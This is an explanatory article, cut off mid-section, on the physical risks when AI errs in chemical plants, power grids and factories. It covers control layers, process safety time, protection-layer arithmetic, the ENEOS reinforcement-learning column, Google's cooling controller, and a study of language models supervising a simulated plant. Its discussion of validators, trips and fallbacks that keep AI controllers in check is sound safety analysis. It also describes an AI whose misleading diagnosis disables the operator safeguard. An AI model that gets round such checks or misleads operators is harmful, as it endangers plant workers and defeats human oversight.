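# Physical consequences of AI errors in chemical plants, power grids and manufacturing

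## How plants, grids and factories are controlled, and why some errors cannot be undone

Chemical plants, power grids and factories depend on operational technology: the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. Automatic control is decades old, but companies have more recently connected artificial intelligence to it, mostly models that learn from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Some of these models adjust temperatures and valves. Others advise operators by predicting when a pump will fail, explaining an alarm or recommending a new operating point.

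A wrong output from an AI model can cause a vessel to overheat, a power line to disconnect, or a machine to cut a thousand parts to the wrong size, even if nobody attacks the system. Correcting the software afterwards fixes some of these problems but not others. Whether it does depends a good deal on the equipment around the AI, in particular on how fast the process moves and whether any safeguard works without the AI.

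### The layers of control

The lowest level of a chemical plant's control system consists of the sensors that measure temperature, pressure, level and flow, and the valves, pumps and heaters that change them. The next level is regulatory control, the automatic feedback loops that hold each measured quantity at its setpoint (the value the loop has to maintain, such as 80 °C). A temperature loop repeatedly compares the thermometer reading with the setpoint and opens the cooling valve a little further if the vessel is too hot. The loop does not check whether the setpoint makes sense, so if someone enters 95 °C instead of 80 °C, it adjusts the valve in the same way until the vessel reaches 95 °C.

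Optimisation software works on a slower cycle, usually minutes to hours. It calculates which setpoints would yield more product or use less energy, then passes them to the loops or proposes them to an operator. The operator watches the unit from a control room, responds to alarms, and can take over a loop by hand.

The safety instrumented system is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and valves. It shuts the process down when a quantity crosses a fixed limit. Engineers call this automatic protective shutdown a trip. A diagram in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the intended order of events as a process value climbs towards an explosion: normal control, then operator action at an alarm level, then a trip, then mechanical protection such as a relief valve.

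Grids and factories have the same layers under other names.

| Layer | Chemical plant | Power grid | Factory line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and moving | Thermometers, level gauges, valves, pumps | Voltage and current sensors, circuit breakers | Cameras, position sensors, motors, grippers |
| Regulatory control | Temperature, pressure, level and flow loops | Generator speed governors, voltage regulators | Motor drives and machine controllers |
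| Optimisation | Software that chooses setpoints | Software that chooses each generator's output | Scheduling and tuning of machine settings |
| People | Control-room operator | Control-room operator | Line operator, quality inspector |
| Automatic protection | Safety instrumented system | Protective relays that open breakers | Guard interlocks, emergency stops, overspeed trips |

The bottom row doesn't show that stopping is safer for some systems than for others. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* notes that the safe state for a large spinning motor is usually to be stopped. A reactor that has cooled down is usually safe too. A grid has no comparable safe state, because its customers need power every second, and when a relay disconnects a line to keep it from burning out, the remaining lines have to carry its load.

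### Where AI enters

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a standard numbering of industrial systems from level 0 (sensors and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). At level 1, some newer controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Models at level 2 search the control system's data for early signs of equipment trouble, and those at level 3 predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators. Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3, and large language models in the business networks.

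The level at which a model operates matters less than what happens to its output. In direct control, the output changes equipment without a person approving each change. Suppose a model computes a coolant flow close to zero for a reactor that needs plenty. The flow loop receives that number as its new setpoint. Because the measured flow is now far above the setpoint, the loop closes the valve until the two match, and the reactor starts to warm. Every component downstream of the model worked as designed, so operators see no equipment fault, and the first sign of trouble is the rising temperature.

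In advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the AI's output, so an error does harm only if it misleads that person about the state of the plant. For example, a model may wrongly indicate that a thermometer has drifted and the vessel is fine. Heat then builds up because the operator, who would otherwise have opened the cooling valve, leaves it where it is. People tend to follow automated output and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. CISA also warns that operators who rely on an AI may miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it.

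Maintenance advice follows a similar path, but more slowly. CISA describes a fictional case where a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk CISA lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. The opposite mistake seems worse, because if the model misses a failing bearing, the machine keeps running and the crew has a reason not to inspect it.

Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, places advisory use and direct control at opposite ends of a spectrum of authority. In *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, Koelemij (2026) argues that the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence gets shorter as the AI moves towards setpoints and control actions. CISA's agencies urge caution with direct control because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Koelemij writes that in advisory use the human remains the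 final barrier. The human does still take the final action, but may not be much of a barrier when the model also supplies their picture of the plant. Safety engineers have a way to quantify how much protection the human provides.

Both routes begin with a wrong output, and a model that passed its tests can start to produce wrong outputs even if nobody changes it. A common cause is distribution shift, in which present conditions differ from those in the training data. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy model drift and lists changes to the production process as one cause. A new catalyst, a different feedstock or a fouled heat exchanger could each be enough to cause it. Accident conditions are an extreme case of distribution shift. A well-run plant spends nearly all its time close to normal, so its records contain few examples of the states that come before an accident, and CISA includes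 the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases among the problems with industrial data. A model is therefore likely to be least reliable when the plant is furthest from normal, which is also when an operator most wants help.

### Harm that outlasts the correction

Many industrial reactions are exothermic (they give off heat) and speed up as they get hotter, with the rate roughly doubling for every 10 °C. The heat leaving through the vessel wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the contents and the coolant. Above a certain temperature, the reaction therefore produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, even at full cooling. Restoring the right setpoint corrects the error only if the contents are still below that temperature. Otherwise, they keep getting hotter until the reactants run out or the vessel vents or bursts.

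Closing a tank's inlet valve stops an overflow but has no effect on material that has already escaped. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (UK Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) estimates that about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from one tank at the Buncefield depot in England before it ignited. The accident did not involve AI. The report warns that in still air a large vapour cloud can linger and explode some time after the flow has stopped, and that the containment wall around a tank does not prevent such a cloud from forming.

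Equipment damaged by overheating or spinning too fast stays damaged after the setting is corrected. A factory with a spare can replace a small motor within hours, but manufacturers build the largest power transformers to order, and a replacement can take a year or more to arrive. Power grids can also fail in a cascade, in which one line disconnects, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, and these overload and disconnect in turn. Operators may then need hours or days to restart generators and reconnect the network piece by piece, even if the original error lasted only minutes.

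Errors in factories can also cause harm without setting off an alarm. If an inspection model passes cracked parts, the line keeps running smoothly and the factory ships the parts. By the time somebody notices, they are inside finished products, mixed with sound parts, and the maker can only trace and recall them. Refineries faced a similar problem in the mid-1970s, when they began using non-linear optimisers to design petrol blends. According to *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, by the automation engineer Gary Rathwell, even experienced blenders had no practical way to spot an invalid answer. Staff therefore tried each proposed blend in test engines and the laboratory before the irreversible step of mixing large volumes.

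### The time available

All of this makes recovery a race, and engineers have a name for its length. Process safety time, as EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it, runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. Recovery is possible only when

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + the equipment's own response time < process safety time.

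People tend to forget the last term on the left. After the operator opens the valve, cold water still has to reach the vessel and draw heat out of it, and the temperature keeps rising in the meantime. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* calls this delay the process lag and sets the operator's deadline earlier to allow for it.

A hypothetical reactor that runs at 80 °C illustrates the calculation. At 120 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it at full capacity, so reaching 120 °C counts as the hazardous event. An AI in direct control sends the near-zero coolant setpoint described above, and the temperature starts to rise by 0.5 °C a minute. For simplicity, the rate is constant within each 10-degree band and doubles at the next.

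| Temperature | Rate of rise | Time in the band | Time since the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 90 to 100 °C | 1 °C a minute | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 100 to 110 °C | 2 °C a minute | 5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 110 to 120 °C | 4 °C a minute | 2.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |

The process safety time is 37.5 minutes. An alarm sounds at 85 °C, ten minutes after the failure, and the operator takes two more minutes to notice it, so detection takes 12 minutes. The operator then takes 8 minutes to work out what is wrong and 3 minutes to restore the coolant by hand, and the cooling takes another 4 minutes to take effect. The full response takes 27 minutes. The temperature peaks at about 97 °C and the reactor recovers.

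If an AI assistant attributes the alarm to a faulty thermometer and the operator spends 20 minutes on the decision instead of 8, the total becomes 39 minutes. The operator eventually responds correctly, but a minute and a half too late.

The table also shows why a quick estimate can mislead. An engineer who divided the 40-degree margin by the starting rate of half a degree a minute would get 80 minutes, more than twice the true figure. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, also start by dividing the margin by the rate of change, counting from the alarm, but they then check the result against a dynamic simulation of the plant to account for non-linear behaviour. They applied the method to a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. In one scenario, a valve at the top of the column shuts and pressure climbs from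 an alarm at 0.9 bar towards the vessel's limit of 5.3 bar. In another, a compressor's discharge heats up from an alarm at 80 °C towards a limit of 120 °C. In a third, liquid drains from the column's base. Industry guidance allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to answer a safety alarm, but all three scenarios left much less time. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not serve as an effective safeguard in any of them. Only automatic equipment can respond fast enough in these scenarios, even if the operator is skilled and the on-screen advice is good.

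Engineers measure the time available from different starting points. A guidance note from InstMC, the UK's Institute of Measurement and Control, measures it from the point at which the trip should act, because it may be impossible to tell when the original failure happened. This is likely to be even harder with a learned model, whose accuracy can decline over weeks with no single moment of failure. The note also gives a common rule of thumb that a trip should be complete in under half the time available. In the invented reactor, a trip at 110 °C leaves two and a half minutes, so it should take less than 75 seconds.

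### Counting the safeguards

A safeguard can work only if it has enough time to act. Layer of protection analysis estimates how often all the safeguards against a deviation will fail together. An engineer multiplies the yearly frequency of the initiating deviation by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose the reactor loses its cooling through a control error once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. The accident frequency is then

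0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one accident in 10,000 years of operation.

These inputs are close to those engineers use. Under the safety standard BS EN 61511, nobody may claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.1 a year, for an ordinary control system. The Leadership Group stressed that real performance may be worse. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, treats an ordinary alarm with a human response as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim a larger reduction, a company has to manage the alarm and the operator to the standard of a safety instrumented system.

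Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the failures are independent. The Leadership Group required every protection layer to be effective, auditable, and independent of the other layers and the initiating event. In the simplest form of the method, a layer that shares a sensor, an operator or a valve with the original failure gets no credit. If a tank gauge sticks, for example, an alarm that relies on the same gauge provides no additional protection.

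An AI can break this rule without any shared hardware. Let the same model set the coolant flow and explain alarms to the operator, and let one error do both kinds of damage: it cuts the cooling, and it produces a reassuring diagnosis. The operator's one-in-ten failure rate described a person with an honest picture of the plant, and that person is no longer in the control room. With the operator's protection gone, the calculation becomes

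0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

ten times the earlier figure, although the trip is as good as before and the operator as competent. For comparison, the Leadership Group's table of tolerable risks for accidents that would kill between one and 50 people starts at 0.0001 a year, and even there the company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A frequency of 0.001 is off the top of the table.

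This is the worst case. If the operator caught half of the wrong diagnoses, the figure would be 0.0005. If the AI caused only a tenth of the deviations and misled the operator each time, and the rest had ordinary causes, the total would be 0.00019, still nearly double the original figure.

British regulators applied the same reasoning before AI assistants existed. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, reported that HSE refuses credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or who has other demands on their time. The Leadership Group had also warned about software aids, particularly when operators come to depend on an "assist" function to tell them when to act. A language model that summarises alarms looks like a more persuasive version of that function. Chambers also cautioned that the method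 suits complex systems poorly, because their failures depend on one another in ways that a single multiplication does not capture. An AI that reads hundreds of signals and advises on many of them adds such dependencies, so the tenfold figure is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

### What an independent trip covers

In the invented reactor, the trip still works even though the AI caused the deviation and the operator believed the wrong explanation, because neither the setpoint nor the diagnosis is an input to the trip. Thirty-five minutes after the failure, the trip's own thermometer reads 110 °C, which is the limit, and its own valve floods the vessel with cold quench liquid. The company loses the batch, but the quench saves the reactor.

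This protection works only while the systems remain separate. Koelemij wants AI and optimisation systems barred from changing trip settings, suppressing safety functions or bypassing safeguards. If the model could do any of these, the same error might also remove the last factor, and the frequency would return to 0.1 a year, meaning an accident every time the deviation occurs. Separate equipment can also fail. Akintoye and Harrow recount that at Buncefield a level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm did not sound, and then the independent switch that should have stopped the flow failed too.

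An optimiser can also make accidents more likely while obeying every limit. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a process safety blog by psmreport, describes a hypothetical AI that learns to run a crude-oil unit right at its constraints because this yields 1 or 2 per cent more product. A sticky valve or a drifting instrument is then enough to push the unit out of control. By the calculation above, if dangerous deviations came once a year instead of once a decade, accidents would be ten times as frequent, even if every safeguard stayed as reliable as before.

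Even a trip that works perfectly cannot prevent all harm, because in a few processes an abrupt stop is itself dangerous. Rathwell describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor that engineers put under digital model-based control around 1980, using software that was not AI in the modern sense. If that control failed, no operator could adjust the pressure quickly enough to prevent a release that could break windows a mile away, but a simple emergency shutdown would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. The engineers therefore built fast automatic sequences that identified the state of the plant and then ramped it down, held it or resumed circulation. Rathwell has a stake in this account, having led such projects and told the story to argue that government regulation of AI in plants is unnecessary, but it is still a good counterexample to the idea that every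 plant can be safely switched off.

A trip also responds only to the quantities it measures. A production line can turn out cracked parts or badly mixed medicine while every temperature and speed stays within limits. Trips can also miss slow damage, such as corrosion caused by a setpoint that is slightly wrong for months. On a grid, trips can spread the harm. Each relay correctly disconnects the line or generator it protects, but enough disconnections in a row cause a blackout.

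## AI in direct control of a distillation column and of data-centre cooling

Since 2022, a learned controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Google gave software direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres a few years earlier. Both companies reported large energy savings and no accidents. The safety record is probably due largely to where the engineers put the AI and the systems they built around it.

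### The butadiene column

The column purifies butadiene, the flammable raw material of synthetic rubber. Butadiene is hard to separate because the substances mixed with it boil at almost the same temperature, so the liquid level in the column has to stay steady. The column can be heated with free waste heat or expensive steam, and a sudden shower can upset the balance. ENEOS had tried ordinary feedback loops and more advanced model-based control, but neither worked well enough. Operators therefore adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the Japanese control-system company that supplied the AI, supported the article's production.

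Yokogawa's controller uses reinforcement learning, so engineers train it by trial and reward instead of writing its rules by hand. The company developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It derives from an earlier algorithm that Cui, Matsubara and Sugimoto (2017), in *Kernel dynamic policy programming*, designed for robots with many quantities to track.

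The name describes the method fairly well. Dynamic policy programming improves the control rule in steps and penalises large changes at each step, which keeps learning stable when data are scarce. The kernel part estimates the value of a situation from its similarity to situations in the training data. The factorial part splits up the choice of action, so that the algorithm doesn't have to evaluate every combination of valve positions. With ten valves of ten positions each, there are ten billion combinations of the hundred individual positions.

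The developers tested this family of algorithms mostly in simulation. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) ran an algorithm closely related to FKDPP on a simulated chemical plant. It learned to make more product and performed comparably to a leading model-based controller. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) showed on the same process that learning could still improve steadily with badly chosen training parameters. On physical equipment, Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara compared reinforcement learning with ordinary feedback control on a rig of three water tanks. These experiments are decent evidence that the method can learn to control a process, but much weaker evidence of how it would control a real column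 in a state that no simulator covered, where a kernel method has few similar situations to draw on.

For Yokkaichi, the team built a simulator from the plant's design information and operating data. The controller received rewards for moving towards the desired state and penalties for moving away from it. Its inputs included the outside temperature, according to a Yokogawa consultant interviewed for Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The article reports that an FKDPP model needs about 30 learning trials. Engineers then compared the controller's proposals with live data and past data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. If they could not explain the controller's behaviour, they returned it to training.

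For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the settings they accepted. This was a sensible precaution, but the settings they rejected were never applied, so nobody learned how the column would have responded to them. After this phase, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns still active.

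The first continuous trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met its specification and concluded that the test had confirmed that reinforcement learning could be used safely in a real plant. After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for about a year more. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it stayed stable through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, and announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. According to Control Global, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the system had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems.

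All of these performance claims come from the vendor and its customer. An outside firm, IoT Analytics, researched whether this was the first formal adoption of its kind, not whether it was safe. FKDPP also won a trade award in 2025, but the judges assessed its novelty, its contribution to plant operations and how widely companies could apply it. ENEOS has good reason to switch off a controller that spoils its butadiene, so four years of continued use is some evidence that this one does not. The steam figure is harder to interpret because it covers only the steam that operators had used to hold the column's level.

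### Google's cooling controller

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind also started by building an advisory system, which recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40 per cent of cooling energy. The operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether Google could automate the job.

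By August 2018, AI was directly controlling data-centre cooling. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits.

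Google listed eight safeguards. Its software discards actions whose outcome it cannot predict with confidence and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks them again. This local check is a validator, which is fixed software that checks a command proposed by an AI before it reaches the equipment. While the AI is in control, Google monitors its compliance with the limits and keeps the cloud software in constant contact with the site. If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches gradually to a neutral state to avoid a sudden jolt, and conventional control rules are ready to take over. Operators can also override the AI at any time.

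Google kept the controller inside a narrower operating range than necessary and accepted smaller energy savings in return. The savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. That is reasonable if the evidence supports it, but operators can see every month how much energy they could save by loosening a safety limit, and they don't see the limit's benefit until something goes wrong.

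Google's data-centre cooling system may not have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as an example without a public primary source, because software that predicts energy use and picks the action expected to use the least could be ordinary predictive control. However, DeepMind's later paper on commercial buildings describes its reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label makes little difference to safety, because a wrong prediction leads to a wrong setpoint in both cases.

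### Difficulties on live equipment

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is more informative about errors. It describes trials run with the building-management company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The AI used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the complex.

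Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 values, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers to run. It generated up to 100,000 candidate combinations, all within 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves. Another 24 limits applied to what the sensors would read afterwards, which the controller had to predict. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and a candidate survived only if

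average prediction + spread between the networks ≤ limit.

Suppose the supply water must stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the networks predict 44 °F on average. A spread of 0.5 °F brings the total to 44.5 °F, so the controller keeps the candidate, but a spread of 1.5 °F brings it to 45.5 °F, so the controller discards it. This rule can fail because all ten networks are trained on the same records, so their predictions can be close together and still wrong.

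The records were a serious problem because the rule-based controller had done much the same thing day after day. A network could predict energy use quite accurately from the other sensor readings while ignoring the settings. Early models did this and still scored well on ordinary tests. But a model that predicts the same result for every setting can't be used to distinguish good commands from bad ones. The safety filter also fails, because it has to accept all the candidate commands or reject them all.

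Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should take more power than running one. They fixed the fault by cutting the inputs from 176 to 50, splitting the network into parts, and training only on data that the AI had generated, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. To generate its data, the AI had to experiment on the real plant, and about 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising setting whose effect was uncertain. A building's cooling system can tolerate such experiments, but they would be indefensible on a column full of butadiene. Yokogawa's team did its trial and error in a simulator.

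Sensors caused trouble too. Some were stuck or reported physically implausible values, and others used different units from the limits they were supposed to be compared with. At times the chillers' own thermometers read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so the controller learned to set a chiller to 47 °F to keep the pipe at its 45 °F limit. This was an improvement, as the paper says, but it depended on the thermometer staying wrong. If a technician correctly recalibrated it, the repair would cause a distribution shift, and the 47 °F setting would produce water 2 °F above the limit until the controller relearned the relationship.

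The limits needed debugging. Building managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but had never had to list them all in advance. One temperature limit was a nested formula involving six other quantities. Some limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too, and some combinations left no permitted action, so the AI handed control back. That failure is fairly benign, but a missing limit is worse because a validator lets the command through and nobody sees a conflict to investigate.

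### What limited the harm

The controllers could adjust very little. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved two valves. In one of the Trane buildings, the controller could set the chilled-water temperature only between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), so a bad setting would mostly have wasted electricity or made the building uncomfortable. An error on the column could be more serious, but the rule-based limits and the plant's separate safety systems remained in force.

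The processes were also slow. If operators could manage the column with an adjustment every 15 minutes, they probably had time to notice most errors and correct them. If the same controller ran a process with a process safety time of two minutes, preventing an accident would depend almost entirely on automatic protection.

Operators could return to ordinary control in every case, but some fallbacks were better than others. The Trane buildings went back to an automatic controller that ran the plant on alternate days, so the staff knew it worked. At Yokkaichi, ordinary automation had never controlled the two valves successfully, so a person has to take them over again if the AI is stopped. After four years, some operators may have had little recent practice.

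A person or an independent check also has to recognise when fallback is necessary. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, ENEOS staff recall that operators phoned during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators in a control room can find it hard to tell a clever new strategy from a mistake. They have since become comfortable with the system, and the staff put its reliability at 100 per cent. Their confidence may be justified, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish from automation bias.

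The automatic check in the Trane buildings had a similar weakness. It switched the AI off if a reading broke a limit by more than an allowed margin. The supply water reading came from the same thermometer the AI used for its optimisation. If that thermometer read too low, the AI would let the water get too warm and the check would not switch the AI off.

### What an accident-free year can show

It is tempting to treat years of operation without an accident as proof that a controller is safe. A short calculation shows how little they prove. Suppose every trial carries the same probability p of an accident, independently of the others. The probability of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

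(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If each day of a year without accidents counts as a trial, the daily probability could be as high as 3/365, which adds up to three accidents a year. Counting hours instead of days gives 3/8,760 an hour, which is still three a year.

| Time without an accident | Highest accident rate still compatible with it |
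|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |
| 30,000 years | 0.0001 a year |

The last two rows match the limits mentioned earlier for an ordinary control system (0.1 a year) and for the start of the British table of tolerable risks (0.0001 a year). No single plant will ever run long enough to demonstrate a rate as low as 0.0001 a year. The true accident rate at Yokkaichi may well be very low, but the reasons to believe this are the narrow limits and the independent protection, rather than the plant's operating record.

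A clean record also reflects the whole plant, including safeguards that may have caught the AI's mistakes. If a trip works 99 times out of 100, an AI could cause 20 dangerous deviations and the plant would still have an 82 per cent chance of no accident. Sakura's claim of no model-related problems is stronger evidence, because it should also rule out errors that the safeguards caught. Counts of how often operators took over or the limits blocked a command would be even more useful.

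Treating the hours as independent trials also overstates the evidence, because two calm hours in a row are practically the same test. For common disturbances, the record at Yokkaichi is good evidence. If the column ran through 100 sudden rainstorms without trouble, the failure probability per storm is at most about 3 per cent. But a steam failure might coincide with a stuck level sensor only once every five years on average, in which case there is a 45 per cent chance that this never happened in four years of operation. If it happened twice and the controller handled it both times, the exact formula, (1 − p)² = 0.05, still allows a failure probability of 78 per cent.

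The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the maintenance shutdown, but the company later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the later account is right, the 35-day trial tested a different model from the one that ran for the following year. Luo and colleagues retrained their models every day.

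A record from one process is even harder to apply to another. ENEOS staff told Yokogawa that they would like to use the AI in their downstream polymerisation plant, but they expect this to be difficult. Polymerisation gives off heat, so a cooling error there could start a runaway reaction. A distillation column's record provides almost no evidence about that risk.

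## Language models supervising a simulated chemical plant

The controllers at Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres adjust settings while a plant runs more or less normally. When something goes wrong in a chemical plant, a person usually has to work out the cause and choose a response, which engineers call abnormal situation management. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), who works at the technology centre of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested whether language models could do this on a simulated plant. He used large reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, without special training for the task. The best one kept the plant running in every test, and he concluded that such models can manage abnormal situations without a human in the loop. However, a short list of fixed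 rules kept the plant running just as well.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a real industrial process and first published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator that separates liquid from vapour, a compressor that returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripper that cleans the liquid product. According to *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), the original version has no feedback loops and is unstable without them. Alhazmi ran a 2015 revision with a published set of control loops.

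The plant trips if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kPa (about 30 times atmospheric pressure) or a temperature of 175 °C. It also trips if the reactor, the separator or the stripper gets too full or too empty. The stripper, for example, must hold between 1 and 8 cubic metres of liquid. The simulation checks these limits against the plant's true state instead of the sensor readings, so a faulty sensor can't prevent a trip.

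Recycling makes the plant sensitive to the mix of reactants in its feed. If one reactant arrives in excess, much of the surplus goes round the loop again instead of leaving with the product, and the pressure climbs. The published control design includes composition trims, which correct the mixture, and override loops, which cut production when the plant gets close to a limit. Alhazmi's version of ordinary control leaves both switched off, but the language model could switch them on.

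### The model's information and powers

The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a simulated 48-hour run. Each time, the software condensed the measurements into a summary that listed the active alarms, the distance to each trip limit, the time left before reaching it at the current rate of change, valves that had reached the end of their travel, and measurements that contradicted one another. The software also projected what would happen if nothing changed.

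The way the summary presented data affected whether the model acted on it. In one scenario, the plant had to lower the share of one component in its product from 54 to 40 per cent. The summary at first gave the target and the measurement side by side, and the model took no action in any of the three runs, which left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two numbers as a separate entry, the model corrected the product every time. An engineer adapting the system to another plant would have to anticipate which quantities the model will fail to act on.

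The model returned one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It could change any of nine setpoints, switch on the composition trims or the override loops, start a prepared procedure such as a 25 or 50 per cent production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. It could not move a valve directly.

An older experiment suggests that this restriction was sensible. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested language models that set the power of two small laboratory heaters. GPT-3.5's average temperature error was about a third larger than that of an ordinary feedback loop on the real heaters, and three times as large in simulation. The model took 34 seconds on average to choose a setting for the real heaters, partly because the heaters kept running while it worked and the temperatures no longer matched its predictions. Some of the models' calculations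 ignored heat loss. One series of predictions was 0.1 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after 30. Current models are far more capable, but the feedback loops in Alhazmi's plant act every 36 seconds, which would still leave little time for reasoning.

A validator checked every action that Alhazmi's models proposed. Fixed rules limited the range of each setpoint, the size of each change, the waiting time between changes, and the number of actions in a run. For setpoint changes and the two extra components, the validator also simulated the next six hours twice, once with the action and once without it. It rejected an action that would

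- trip the plant when doing nothing would not,
- bring a trip forward by more than six minutes, or
- cut further into a minimum safety margin for pressure or temperature than doing nothing would.

After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once.

### The results

Alhazmi built 13 scenarios. In five of them, ordinary control was enough and the right response was to leave the plant alone. In another five, the reactor pressure always reached its limit under ordinary control. The remaining three required a change in the product that ordinary control could not achieve. He ran each scenario with three different patterns of random measurement noise, known as seeds, giving 39 runs for each controller. He tested three language models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 156 supervised runs.

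| Controller | Trips in 39 runs | Runs in which the model named the right cause at least once | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | 15 | – | – |
| Ordinary control with both extra components on | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

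In one of the successful runs, a change in the feed mixture made the reactor pressure climb, and an alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. The model diagnosed a problem with the mixture, tested the composition trims in a simulator and proposed switching them on. The validator approved, and the software applied the action three minutes after the alarm. The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under ordinary control it tripped after about six. The alarm came about three hours before that trip, so the model had plenty of time to act.

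Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort was also cautious. In the 15 runs that tripped under ordinary control, it kept peak pressure slightly lower than the controller did with both components permanently on. But it also ran one of the reactant feeds about 19 per cent lower, a large enough reduction for a plant owner to notice.

### The three failures

In the first failure, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a change in the feed mixture for a sticking valve. This was the hardest scenario, with the plant running at high production. The model switched on the override loops and kept correcting setpoints, but the mixture remained wrong, and after 11.6 hours the stripper overfilled and tripped the plant. With the same noise but at high effort, the model identified the right cause and switched on the composition trims. Expecting this to disturb the liquid levels, it also cut production in stages while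 the trims took effect, and the plant kept running. This is a single pair of runs, and Alhazmi does not claim to have measured the effect of reasoning effort. Ordinary control also tripped in this scenario, so the low-effort model failed to rescue a plant that was already in danger.

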